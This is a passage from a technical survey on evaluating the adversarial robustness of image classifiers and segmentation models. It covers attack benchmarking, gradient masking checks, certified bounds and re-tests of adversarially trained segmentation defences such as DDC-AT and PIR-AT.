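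The authors call the score on one model "local optimality" and the average over all models "global optimality". The local scores contain more examples of attacks that do well on a standard model and badly on others. The table gives scores for four attacks under an ℓ2 limit, which restricts the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The last column is for k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes gradients unreliable.

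| Attack | Standard classifier | Adversarially trained, Stutz and others | Adversarially trained, Wang and others | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 98.9% | 62.5% | 98.4% | 37.6% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 97.4% | 95.6% | 1.2% |
| APGD | 96.8% | 94.9% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

The four attacks are within about 2 points of each other on the standard classifier but range from 1.2% to 95.8% on k-winners-take-all. ALMA, a classifier attack from the same family as ALMAProx, is the best of the four on the standard classifier but falls far behind on one of the two adversarially trained ones. APGD is last on the standard classifier, by a tenth of a point, but is the only one to stay above 94% on all these models.

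FAB fooled the classifier on 98.2% of the images, but it scored only 1.2% because its perturbations were far larger than the best ones in the pool. An evaluator who checked only whether FAB eventually succeeded would have missed the problem.

Averaging over models can also hide such failures. FAB's mean ℓ2 score over the five CIFAR-10 classifiers is about 75%, but it would be 94% without the k-winners-take-all model. Cinà and colleagues average the scores so that an attack cannot rank highly by suiting a single model. This makes sense for a general ranking, but someone testing a particular defence would learn more from the local scores on the models most similar to it.

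Differences between implementations can be just as large. Under an ℓ1 limit on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code had a global score of 90.9%, and the ART library's version had 26%. The ART version restarts from five random points instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ limit, the original APGD scored 39.1% with a cross-entropy loss, and the AdvLib library's version scored 97% with a loss based on differences between logits.

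On the standard classifier under the ℓ2 limit, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and never computed a gradient. It succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably those that the classifier already got wrong. Its published score is nevertheless 66.2%, although by the score's definition it should be close to zero. The calculation probably departs from the definition in how it handles images on which the attack fails, so anyone using these scores should read them alongside the success rate and the number of queries.

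### Running the reference on the defended model

Because of these reversals, the test has two parts. The evaluator first compares the evaluation attack with the reference on a standard model, where the result is easiest to interpret. This comparison catches weak losses and faulty code. If the attack passes, the evaluator also runs the reference on the defended model at several budgets.

The second part needs several budgets for the same reason as the first. The table shows the share of pixels that the adversarially trained PIR-AT UPerNet from Croce and colleagues still labels correctly under attack. On clean images, the model labels 92.7% of pixels correctly.

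| Budget | SegPGD | SEA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.7% | 88.6% | 0.1 points |
| 8/255 | 74.2% | 71.7% | 2.5 points |
| 12/255 | 45.3% | 28.1% | 17.2 points |

The obvious budget to test is 4/255, the perturbation size the model was trained against. SegPGD looks as strong as SEA there. The model's accuracy under the two attacks differs by 0.1 points, which is no more than the standard deviation under SEA over three random seeds, and its mIoU is slightly lower under SegPGD (64.8% against 64.9%). Because the model resists perturbations of this size, SEA reduces its clean accuracy by only 4 points, so a weaker attack can't do much worse. At 12/255, SEA reduces it by nearly 65 points, and the difference between the attacks becomes clear.

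SegPGD failed the first part of the test, trailing SEA by up to 11.9 points on the standard UPerNet. An evaluator who skipped that part and tested SegPGD only on the defended model at 4/255 would have missed this weakness.

The gap measured on one model cannot be used to correct results on another. SegPGD trailed SEA by 0.4, 2.1 and 2.4 points at the same three budgets on the PIR-AT UPerNet for ADE20K, and by 2.0, 5.2 and 8.5 points on the Segmenter. The gap also depends on how the evaluator runs the attack. With the APGD version of SegPGD from Matyasko and colleagues, the gap on the Pascal VOC UPerNet at 12/255 would be only 7.8 points.

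AttackBench's area formula can combine results at different budgets into one score for segmentation if pixel accuracy replaces the share of images classified correctly. The scores below are for the two older attacks from Croce and colleagues on the Pascal VOC UPerNets. I calculated them using SEA as the best-known result and straight lines between the measured budgets.

| Attack | Standard model, up to 1/255 | Defended model, up to 12/255 |
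|---|---|---|
| SegPGD | 85% | 80% |
| CosPGD, as first re-implemented | 79% | 64% |

Both attacks fall further short on the defended model, and the shortfall grows much more for CosPGD than for SegPGD. These figures are rough, partly because each curve has only four points, including the clean accuracy. AttackBench would also continue to the budget where the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, but on the defended model SEA still leaves 28.1% of pixels correct at the largest budget tested.

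If the reference attack gives the defended model a lower score, the evaluator should publish that score because it is a tighter upper bound on robustness. The attack that needs less compute is still useful for work that requires many evaluations, such as comparing versions of a model during development, and the reference can then be run on the final candidates. If even that takes too much compute, a random subset of images can reveal a large gap, as the 160 images did for ALMAProx.

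A small gap between SegPGD and SEA on a defended model is harder to interpret than a large one, because gradient masking could leave both attacks with similar scores that greatly overstate the model's robustness.

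## Checks when no stronger attack is at hand

An evaluator who suspects gradient masking or has no stronger attack to run has to look for signs that the attack itself failed, or use a test that doesn't depend on gradients.

### How masking defeats a well-tuned attack

A gradient attack can fail on a model that is no harder to fool. Suppose we multiply all the logits of a standard segmentation model by 100. The largest logit at each pixel is still the largest, so the predictions and the true robustness stay the same, but the gradient changes. At a pixel where the correct class led its only serious rival by 5, the rival had a probability of about 0.007, which gave the attack a small but usable gradient. The lead is now 500 and the rival's probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which a 32-bit number can store only as zero, so the pixel contributes nothing to the gradient.

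Better step sizes, more iterations and restarts do not restore the gradient signal. Most of the newer losses do not either, because the Jensen-Shannon, masked and Tsallis losses all multiply the cross-entropy gradient by a weight, so their gradients are zero wherever that gradient is zero. All three of SEA's attacks would fail together on most pixels. The cosine loss that Halmosi and colleagues used would still work because it ignores the scale of the logits, but an evaluator would have to know to try it.

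Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described such effects in 2018 as "obfuscated gradients", and Carlini and colleagues published their evaluation guidelines a year later. But in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues found that 13 newer defences were also less robust than claimed. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) say in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that researchers had mostly neglected the guidelines because they are hard to apply.

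Pintor and colleagues distinguish two kinds of masking. Gradients are "shattered" when part of the model has no useful derivative. For example, if a defence rounds colour values to a few levels, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves, even though a small change can push a value across a rounding threshold. The usual remedy is to compute the gradient as if the rounding step left its input unchanged. Gradients are "stochastic" when the model adds randomness, so each gradient reflects one random draw. The remedy is to average the loss over many draws.

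Even where gradients are usable, a strong attack can miss many adversarial examples. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tests a defence by Mustafa and colleagues that restricts a classifier's internal features. It reports robust accuracy of 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. FAB also follows gradients, so the gradients must have been informative enough to break the model, yet APGD overstated its accuracy more than tenfold. On the k-winners-take-all defence, FAB failed instead.

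In segmentation, gradient masking is most likely in defences that process the image before segmenting it. Croce and colleagues mention two that remove noise, one with an autoencoder and one with a Wiener filter. The original evaluations used only limited attacks, and stronger attacks have broken similar defences for classifiers. Croce and colleagues say that adversarial training typically does not cause gradient masking.

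### Larger budgets and more iterations

One of the simplest checks is to keep raising the perturbation budget. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so an attack on a classifier should always succeed. In segmentation, replacing a street scene with a picture of empty sky would make the prediction wrong at nearly every pixel. A score that levels off well above zero as the budget grows therefore suggests that the attack's search failed.

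A score that falls only slowly as the perturbation budget grows can also be a sign of a weak attack. On the Pascal VOC PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, Croce and colleagues' re-implementation of CosPGD left 7.1% of pixels correct at 2/255, 6.5% at 4/255 and 4.5% at 8/255. Quadrupling the budget should have lowered accuracy far more. SEA left 0.2% of pixels correct at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

An attack that reaches zero accuracy at a large budget can still be weak at smaller ones. On an ADE20K UPerNet trained with two-step adversarial training, SegPGD left 9.9% of pixels correct at 1/255, and accuracy was clearly heading for zero. At 0.5/255 it left 41.1% correct, while SEA left 27.5%. A large budget can also make a useless attack look effective, because random noise of that size may ruin the predictions by itself. An evaluator should run random noise at the same budget and check that the attack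 does much better.

Running the attack for more iterations can show that it originally stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues cite two flawed evaluations that used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. But with the scaled logits above, the score would hardly change from the first iteration onwards, and an evaluator who looked only at the last hundred iterations could mistake this for convergence. APGD's curve can also flatten at a poor solution, because APGD keeps shortening its steps.

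### What the loss curve leaves out

A higher loss does not always mean a more successful attack, so the loss plots that evaluators often use to check an attack's progress can mislead. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a ten-class image classifier at 8/255. One perturbed image had a cross-entropy loss of 1.196, but the attack failed because the correct class still had the highest probability, 30%, with the next at 20%. Another perturbation of the same image had a lower loss, 1.057, but succeeded because a wrong class had a probability of 57% and the correct class had 35%.

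The overlap grows with the number of classes, K. If a prediction is correct, its class has a probability of at least 1/K, so the loss is at most log K. If it is wrong, some other class is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. A loss between these two values can come from a correct or a wrong prediction. The upper limit is 2.3 with ten classes, 2.9 with the 19 classes of Cityscapes and 5.0 with the 150 of ADE20K.

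In a segmentation attack, this ambiguity adds up over every pixel. Plotting the number of misclassified pixels beside the loss takes almost no extra work. If the loss rises while the count stays flat, the attack is working on the wrong pixels or pushing them in an unhelpful direction. If both are flat, the attack may have converged or may have no gradient to follow, and the plot doesn't show which.

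### Planting an adversarial example

The checks so far wait for something to look wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues instead modify the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, their test works as follows:

1. Sample random points well inside the perturbation budget and others on its boundary.
2. Run them through the defended model up to its last layer and record the internal features.
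3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the clean image and the inner points and one for the boundary points. Skip the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original's, since unusually large or small logits can make an attack fail.
5. Run the original attack on the modified model.

Every boundary point is now a known adversarial example. The score is the share of images on which the attack finds one, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. A random search with about the same number of queries shows how hard the test is. If it does nearly as well as the attack, passing is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

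The researchers applied this test to 13 published defences, all of which they or others had broken, and the original attack failed it on 11 of them. One was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken before. Its original attack scored 0.04, which led the researchers to inspect the code. The batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations, were still updating their statistics during the attack, so the model kept changing. Freezing these layers and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 1.0 and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The problems were a bug and too short a search, and masking was not demonstrated. The test detected the weak attack without anyone having to guess the cause first.

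The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the prediction on images the model had already misclassified. The test cannot detect this error because the modified model is built to classify every clean image correctly, so the two labels always agree. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

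An attack can also fail the test and still be useful. Four of the improved attacks failed even though they had broken the defences they targeted. They may not have been the best attacks available, or the modified model may have been harder to attack than the original, which the paper warns can happen if the test is tuned too aggressively.

All 13 defences were for image classifiers. A segmentation version looks feasible, because many segmentation networks also end in a linear layer, which they apply at every pixel. An evaluator could train a replacement layer that predicts one class across the clean image and another across the image with the planted perturbation. That perturbation would then make the prediction at every pixel wrong, and the share of pixels that an attack left correct would measure how far it fell short. This would be hard because a single layer would have to separate hundreds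 of thousands of pixels perfectly, whereas the classifier version separates one set of features per image.

### Automatic indicators of failure

Pintor and colleagues turned known ways for an attack to fail into six automatic alarms, each with a suggested fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Approximate the derivative of the faulty component |
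| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over the randomness |
| Silent success | An earlier perturbation fooled the model but the final one does not | Keep the best perturbation |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last 10 iterations | Use more iterations or larger steps |
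| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Evaluators check for the first two problems on a small sample before running the full attack, because either one would make the rest of the run pointless. Silent success was common. The PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last perturbation even if an earlier one had worked. The last two fixes need human judgement because there is no general recipe for adapting an attack to a new defence.

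The experiments cover image classifiers, an audio model that recognises keywords, and malware detectors. Several indicators would need changes for segmentation. The first uses the gradient for the whole input. In the scaled-logit example, a few pixels close to flipping would keep that gradient above zero while most pixels contributed nothing. Counting the correctly classified pixels with a zero gradient would catch this. Silent success would have to mean that an earlier perturbation left fewer pixels correct than the final one.

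Even if the checks find no problem, a stronger attack might still lower the score. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Transferred perturbations

A white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can, so if an attack without access to the gradients lowers the model's score more than one with access, the white-box attack must have missed stronger perturbations. The easiest way to check is to compute perturbations on another model whose gradients are usable and apply them to the defended model.

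SEA has no black-box component, but Croce and colleagues ran a transfer test on their PIR-AT Segmenter for ADE20K. They attacked two other Segmenters with masked cross-entropy and fed the perturbed images to the PIR-AT model, which labels 69.1% of pixels correctly on clean images. The figures show the share of pixels it still labelled correctly.

| Source of the perturbations | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
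|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Segmenter | 68.8% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| Adversarially trained Segmenter | 66.3% | 63.1% | 57.4% |
| The model itself, with SEA | 55.3% | 33.3% | 8.9% |

The white-box attack is far stronger at every budget. SEA's combination of three attacks only partly explains this, because masked cross-entropy alone left 36.2% at 8/255 when it had access to the model. Croce and colleagues take the result as further support for the model's robustness.

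The transfer test gives weak support, because the transferred attacks did so little damage. Perturbations from the standard model lowered the PIR-AT model's accuracy by half a point at 8/255, so they could have exposed masking only if SEA had done almost nothing. Perturbations from the adversarially trained model are more useful, but if masking had caused SEA to leave 60% of pixels correct instead of 33.3%, they would still not have revealed that the score was nearly 27 points too high. A source model closer to the target makes the check more sensitive. For a defence that adds a denoiser, an obvious choice is the same network without the denoiser.

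### A label-only attack on segmentation and detection

A more direct check would search for adversarial examples on the defended model itself, without gradients. One candidate is DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It uses only the model's final output, so masked gradients cannot directly interfere with it.

DPAttack assigns each colour value a direction, up or down, and looks for the smallest step in those directions that fools the model. To choose the initial directions, it adds random noise to the image, strongest at the spatial frequencies where the image varies most, and keeps only the sign of each change. This tends to produce patches of neighbouring values with the same direction. The attack then reverses the directions in groups of patches, keeps a reversal if a smaller step now fools the model, and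 moves on to smaller groups.

The researchers tested it on Segment Anything (SAM), a model that outlines objects, and on Faster R-CNN, an object detector. An attack on SAM counted as successful if it pushed the IoU of the predicted outline below 0.5. An attack on the detector counted as successful if it pushed the average precision on the image, which is lowered by both missed objects and wrong boxes, below 0.2. The table gives success rates for ADBA, an earlier label-only attack, and for the best variant of DPAttack.

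| Task | Queries allowed | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 50 | 4.5% | 36.0% |
| Segmentation | 1,000 | 43.5% | 68.0% |
| Detection | 50 | 17.0% | 43.5% |
| Detection | 1,000 | 39.5% | 70.5% |

These are large gains, and a thousand queries per image is practical for an evaluator, since SEA runs 900 iterations that each need a gradient as well. But DPAttack is unproven as a test for masking. Both models were undefended, so the experiment does not show whether it would beat a white-box attack on a segmentation model with masked gradients. Even on these models, it failed on about three in ten images, and it counts an outline with an IoU of 0.49 as a complete success. An evaluator who reports pixel accuracy would need a version that keeps lowering the score past the threshold.

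Its results on robust classifiers suggest that it would often be too weak to contradict a white-box score. Liu and colleagues fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier on 50.5% of images within 1,000 queries at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. At 0.03, just under 8/255, the figure was 28%. Some of that resistance is presumably real, but when a label-only attack fails, as with any other attack, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. If it does more damage than the white-box attack, the evaluator has found a problem with the white-box evaluation. A black-box check for segmentation need not be limited to labels, because the evaluator also has access to the model's probabilities, which contain much more information.

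### Certified lower bounds

All these checks can lower confidence in a score, but none can show that the score is close to the truth. That takes a lower bound. Randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a widely used guarantee in 2019, provides one by changing the model. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the original model on each and returns the most common answer. If one class wins with probability p above 1/2, no perturbation with a Euclidean (ℓ2) length below

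R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed model's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, R is about 0.17.

For segmentation, the same procedure can run at every pixel with one shared set of noisy images. Each pixel's guarantee covers every perturbation shorter than R, so the guarantees hold simultaneously. The share of pixels that are both correct and certified is then a lower bound on the smoothed model's robust accuracy. This bound may be loose, because a single perturbation may be unable to flip all the uncertified pixels.

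The probabilities are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, so any certificate can be wrong, and the errors add up across pixels. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1024 × 512 image could contain more than 500 false ones. A guarantee for the whole image requires a stricter threshold at each pixel, which means using more copies or certifying fewer pixels.

Such a bound does not bracket the SEA scores in this field, because it uses a different norm. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a 1024 × 512 colour image can have a Euclidean length of up to 39, over 200 times the radius in the example. That radius, 0.17, guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.03/255. Even with p = 0.999, the guarantee reaches only 0.16/255, below the smallest budget that researchers commonly use on undefended segmentation models. Covering 8/255 at that p would require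 noise with a standard deviation almost 13 times the full range of colour values, which would destroy the image.

The bound also applies to the smoothed model, not the network inside it. To bracket the smoothed model's true robustness, an evaluator would have to attack it under the same ℓ2 limit, averaging gradients over the noise. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified defences for classifiers, which include smoothing, did not yet match the robustness of adversarial training.

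## Re-testing adversarially trained segmentation models

Researchers have claimed several times that segmentation models are robust, first because of their architecture and later because of their training. Stronger attacks have since overturned most of these claims.

### The early claim about architecture

Arnab and colleagues compared segmentation architectures and concluded that networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip past some layers, are "inherently more robust than chain-like networks". They also found that processing an image at several scales helps further, and they recommended networks that combine both, such as DeepLab v2, for safety-critical uses. However, they wrote that no network did well under their more effective iterative attack. At 8/255, the multiscale DeepLab v2 kept only 21.5% of its clean IoU. Later papers often treat this work as the source of the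 view that segmentation models are inherently robust, which is a broader claim than theirs.

Gu and colleagues took the broader reading in 2022, writing that this early study demonstrated "the inherent robustness of standard segmentation models". They were referring mainly to perturbations transferred from one network to another, which did work poorly. Iterative perturbations computed on the multiscale DeepLab v2 left an older network, FCN8, with 78.5% of its clean IoU, while a direct attack left it with 15.2%.

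Even the narrower claim rests on weak attacks. On Cityscapes, a single large step did more damage at large budgets than the iterative attack, which Arnab and colleagues attributed to the dataset. But an iterative attack searches the same budget more thoroughly, so it should do at least as much damage as one step. Its objective may have been part of the problem, since it pushed every pixel towards the least likely class when any wrong class would have been enough. Halmosi and colleagues later ran ten attacks at 8/255 on standard PSPNets and DeepLabv3s, all with residual connections, and every model ended with an mIoU of 0.00%. Architectures may still differ in robustness at smaller budgets.

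Arnab and colleagues caught two false signs of robustness. Recompressing the attacked images as JPEGs of random quality raised DeepLab v2's IoU from 15.5% to 47.7%. When they averaged the attack's gradients over many random recompressions, the IoU fell to 19.7%. Adding a conditional random field, a component that smooths the predicted labels, also seemed to help, but only because it made the predictions more confident, which shrank the gradients. Attacks aimed at the least likely class worked about equally well with and without it.

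### DDC-AT and its original evaluation

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) published the first detailed study of adversarial training for segmentation, *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*. Their baseline was ordinary adversarial training on batches of half clean and half perturbed images, a mixture meant to preserve performance on clean images. They argued that when an attack changes the predicted class at a pixel, the network represents the clean and perturbed versions of that pixel very differently, so one set of output layers struggles to learn both.

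Their method, DDC-AT, therefore splits the network into three branches during training:

- The main branch learns from all perturbed pixels, and from clean pixels whose predicted class survives the attack.
- The auxiliary branch learns from clean pixels whose predicted class changes under attack.
- The mask branch learns to predict which of the other two should handle each clean pixel.

As training continues, the attack changes fewer predictions and more clean pixels move to the main branch. The final network keeps only that branch, so it takes no more compute to run than a standard model.

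The training attack took three steps of 0.01 from the clean image, within a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). The main evaluation used the same attack with one to seven steps. The table shows the mIoU of PSPNets on Pascal VOC.

| Training | Clean | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 18.9% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 74.3% | 68.1% | 44.5% | 27.9% |
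| DDC-AT | 76.0% | 75.6% | 47.9% | 33.8% |

Two steps of 0.01 can change a colour value by at most 0.02, so the 75.6% was not measured at the full stated budget. DDC-AT's score fell by more than half between two and six steps. Xu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the scores had converged, because using 10 or 20 steps instead of six changed the mIoU by no more than 2.5%. When Gu and colleagues attacked the released model with 20 steps of PGD, its mIoU was 19.0%. Their attack started from a random point, and the original scores were averages over two training runs, which may explain some of the difference.

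The original results also included the C&W attack, which Carlini and Wagner designed for classifiers. It reduced the standard PSPNet's mIoU to 3.3%, lower than six steps of the main attack did, but left the DDC-AT model at 67.4%, twice the score under the six-step attack. Xu and colleagues took this high score as evidence that the defence also works against attacks it had not seen in training. But the six-step attack, which is simpler, had already done far more damage, so the score was better evidence that C&W did a poor job of finding damaging perturbations on this model, much as ALMAProx later did on others.

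They also found that the share of clean pixels whose predicted class changed under the training attack fell almost to zero. They took this to mean that the pixels had moved away from the decision boundary. But the share would fall in the same way if the network had only learned to resist three attack steps from the clean image, and this explanation better fits the steep drop in mIoU when the attack takes a few more steps.

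### From a third of the score to none

Gu and colleagues were the first to show how much DDC-AT's score depended on the number of attack steps. They proposed SegPGD-AT, which perturbs the training images with their SegPGD attack but keeps the half-clean batches. The PSPNet they trained with seven attack steps had an mIoU of 17.0% on Pascal VOC after 100 iterations of SegPGD at 8/255, and they presented the method as the new state of the art.

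Croce and colleagues then showed that perturbations a quarter the size of those used in training could break the DDC-AT PSPNet for Pascal VOC. At 2/255, SEA left 0.2% of pixels classified correctly, while SegPGD left 3.9%. The PSPNet that Xu and colleagues had trained with ordinary adversarial training also failed, with 0.0% accuracy at 4/255.

The widest re-test covers 22 adversarially trained models. Halmosi and colleagues took the DDC-AT and ordinary adversarially trained (PGD-AT) networks from the public release and trained further versions on perturbed images only. The table shows their DeepLabv3 results on Cityscapes under all ten attacks at 8/255.

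| Training | Perturbed share of batch | Clean accuracy | Clean mIoU | Attacked accuracy | Attacked mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 93.1% | 67.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT | half | 92.8% | 64.0% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| PGD-AT | half | 92.6% | 63.3% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| SegPGD-AT | half | 91.8% | 59.9% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD-AT | all | 84.7% | 34.8% | 48.4% | 15.7% |
| SegPGD-AT | all | 84.0% | 33.3% | 68.8% | 20.7% |

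Of the twelve networks tested after training on half-clean batches, across two architectures and two datasets, none kept more than 0.51% of its pixels correct. Attacks that search for the smallest sufficient perturbation gave similar results. DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT models resisted perturbations below about 0.5/255, and standard models resisted those below about 0.25/255. Both limits are smaller than one step of an ordinary image file's colour scale, so the training added almost no robustness.

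The original SegPGD-AT models were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own with the original code, and these may not match the originals. In the original paper, the three-step SegPGD-AT PSPNet on Pascal VOC came within about half a point of DDC-AT's clean mIoU, but the retrained PSPNet trailed DDC-AT by 16 points on clean images. The re-test therefore shows that the published training method can produce a network with no robustness, but nobody has run these attacks on the networks behind the original scores. Those scores are still doubtful because they were measured with 100 iterations of SegPGD, a much weaker test than the one that broke DDC-AT.

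Researchers also disagree about what was wrong with DDC-AT. Halmosi and Jelasity concluded in 2023 that its networks only obfuscate their gradients, after an attack on the internal features succeeded where attacks on the output alone had stalled. Later results make this less convincing. SEA attacks only the output, yet it reduced the Pascal VOC model's score to zero, and projected Adam with plain cross-entropy nearly did the same to a Cityscapes model. The gradients may have hindered short attacks, but they were evidently good enough for a better search, and the networks were also easy to fool.

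### Clean batches, attack steps and training time

Halmosi and Jelasity identified the half-clean batches as the decisive mistake, and the table above supports this. The two SegPGD-AT rows are the best-controlled comparison because the same group trained both networks and changed only the batches. Replacing the clean half with perturbed images raised accuracy under attack from 0.00% to 68.8%. A plausible explanation is that training on clean images reinforces the network's reliance on fragile features, and a weak training attack does little to reduce it.

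Training only on perturbed images is not enough to make a model robust. On Pascal VOC, the same change to SegPGD-AT raised attacked accuracy to between 46% and 48%, but attacked mIoU only to about 6%. Croce and colleagues also trained a model without clean images, and it had almost no robustness when the training attack was short.

Their experiments varied the number of attack steps, the length of training and the backbone, which is the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Segmentation models usually start from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The backbone is called clean if that training was ordinary and robust if it was adversarial. The table gives the accuracy of UPerNets on Pascal VOC under SEA. Each attack step takes about as much computation as a normal training update, so training with k steps multiplies the computation by k + 1. The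 cost column measures computation in units of 50 epochs of standard training and excludes the backbone's earlier training.

| Backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 50 | 3 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Clean | 2 | 300 | 18 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Clean | 5 | 50 | 6 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Clean | 5 | 300 | 36 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% |
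| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs of training, changing only the backbone raises accuracy at 4/255 from 2.6% to 86.7%. Training for six times as long, or using five steps instead of two, has almost the same effect at 4/255. The remedies differ more at 8/255, where training with five steps for 50 epochs gives accuracy 21 points higher than two steps for 300 epochs and takes a third of the compute.

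The last two rows are PIR-AT models. With a sixth of the compute, five-step PIR-AT matches 300 epochs of five-step training from a clean backbone. This saving depends on having an already trained robust classifier, but such classifiers are freely available.

Longer training does not always make up for using too few attack steps. On the harder ADE20K dataset, 128 epochs of two-step training from a clean backbone left 0.4% of pixels correct at 4/255. Starting from a robust backbone raised this to 45.9%, and using five steps with a clean backbone raised it to 52.2%. Croce and colleagues point out that two steps and 50 epochs are enough to train a robust ImageNet classifier, so what works for classifiers did not work for segmentation here.

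DDC-AT used a clean backbone, three attack steps and half-clean batches, any of which could have contributed to its failure. The PSPNet architecture doesn't explain the failure, since a PSPNet trained with PIR-AT still classified 50.6% of pixels correctly at 8/255, with an mIoU of 11.2%. None of these studies combined half-clean batches with a robust backbone, so they don't show whether the clean images do as much harm when the rest of the training is sound.

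Comparing scores from different attacks can also be misleading. The same PSPNet has a lower mIoU under SEA than the 17.0% published for SegPGD-AT on the same architecture and dataset, but the published figure comes from a much weaker attack.

### What survives

The PIR-AT UPerNets have the strongest results that hold up under re-testing. At 8/255, twice the budget used in training, the smaller of the two Pascal VOC models classifies 71.7% of pixels correctly under SEA and almost exactly the same share under the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues. Its mIoU is 34.6% under SEA and 32.8% under the ten attacks. For the larger model, the two groups measured accuracies of 71.0% under SEA and 70.6% under the ten attacks, with mIoUs of 36.4% and 32.7%.

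The value of this agreement depends on how independent the two tests were. The difference in image handling alone changes the smaller model's clean mIoU from 75.2% to 72.1%, though its clean accuracy barely changes. The ten attacks also include two of SEA's three losses. If the attack names follow the order in the main text of Halmosi and colleagues, the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses left 74.0% and 74.1% of pixels correct in their test, compared with 73.9% and 74.0% in the test by Croce and colleagues. Another group can therefore reproduce the accuracy result with different image handling.

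The mIoU figures agree partly by chance. The same two losses left mIoUs of about 35% in one set-up and 41% in the other. In the second set-up, SEA's class-balanced loss and its search over combinations lowered the final figure to 34.6%, close to what the other group found without either.

Six of the ten attacks are unrelated to SEA, so they would be a more independent check. On the smaller model, however, the best of them left 80.8% of pixels correct, 9 points more than SEA. Attacks this weak on that model had little chance of finding a weakness that SEA had missed, and they found none. Matyasko and colleagues provided better evidence in 2026, when their combined Tsallis attacks lowered the accuracy by only another half a point.

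An accuracy of about 71% is therefore a well-tested upper bound on this model's robustness, though all the attacks used to establish it are gradient-based. The measured robustness also depends on the metric. Halmosi and colleagues found that mIoU averaged over individual images falls to 13%.

### Clean accuracy as a warning sign

Robust image classifiers are usually less accurate than standard ones on clean images. DDC-AT seemed to avoid almost all of this drop in accuracy, which made Halmosi and colleagues suspicious enough to re-test it. In their Cityscapes results, the networks that kept nearly all of their clean accuracy had no robustness, and the ones with some robustness lost about half of their clean mIoU.

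In the Pascal VOC ablation, the two-step model that failed at 4/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.4% and an mIoU of 77.4%, compared with 93.4% and 77.2% for the standard UPerNet. This was the only one of the six training runs that didn't reduce clean performance, and also the only one that produced no useful robustness.

PIR-AT is a partial counterexample. Its smaller UPerNet loses less than a point of clean accuracy and about 2 points of mIoU on Pascal VOC, yet it keeps most of its accuracy under every attack described so far. Some of the loss is in its robust backbone, which classifies 72.7% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary version. PIR-AT also trains at 4/255, half the budget of the other defences, which probably makes the trade-off milder.

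The loss of clean accuracy is easier to see on other models. The PIR-AT PSPNet has a clean mIoU of 68.9% on Pascal VOC, 7 points below DDC-AT. On ADE20K, the PIR-AT UPerNet reaches 31.7%, compared with 41.1% for a standard UPerNet. Robust segmentation models that lose almost no clean accuracy are thus possible, but so far they are the exception.

Unusually high clean accuracy is a reason to attack a model harder, but a large loss of clean accuracy is not evidence of robustness. The SegPGD-AT PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained on half-clean batches of Pascal VOC images had a clean mIoU 17 points lower than the standard model's, and the ten attacks still reduced its mIoU to 0.02%.

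### Erosion Attack training

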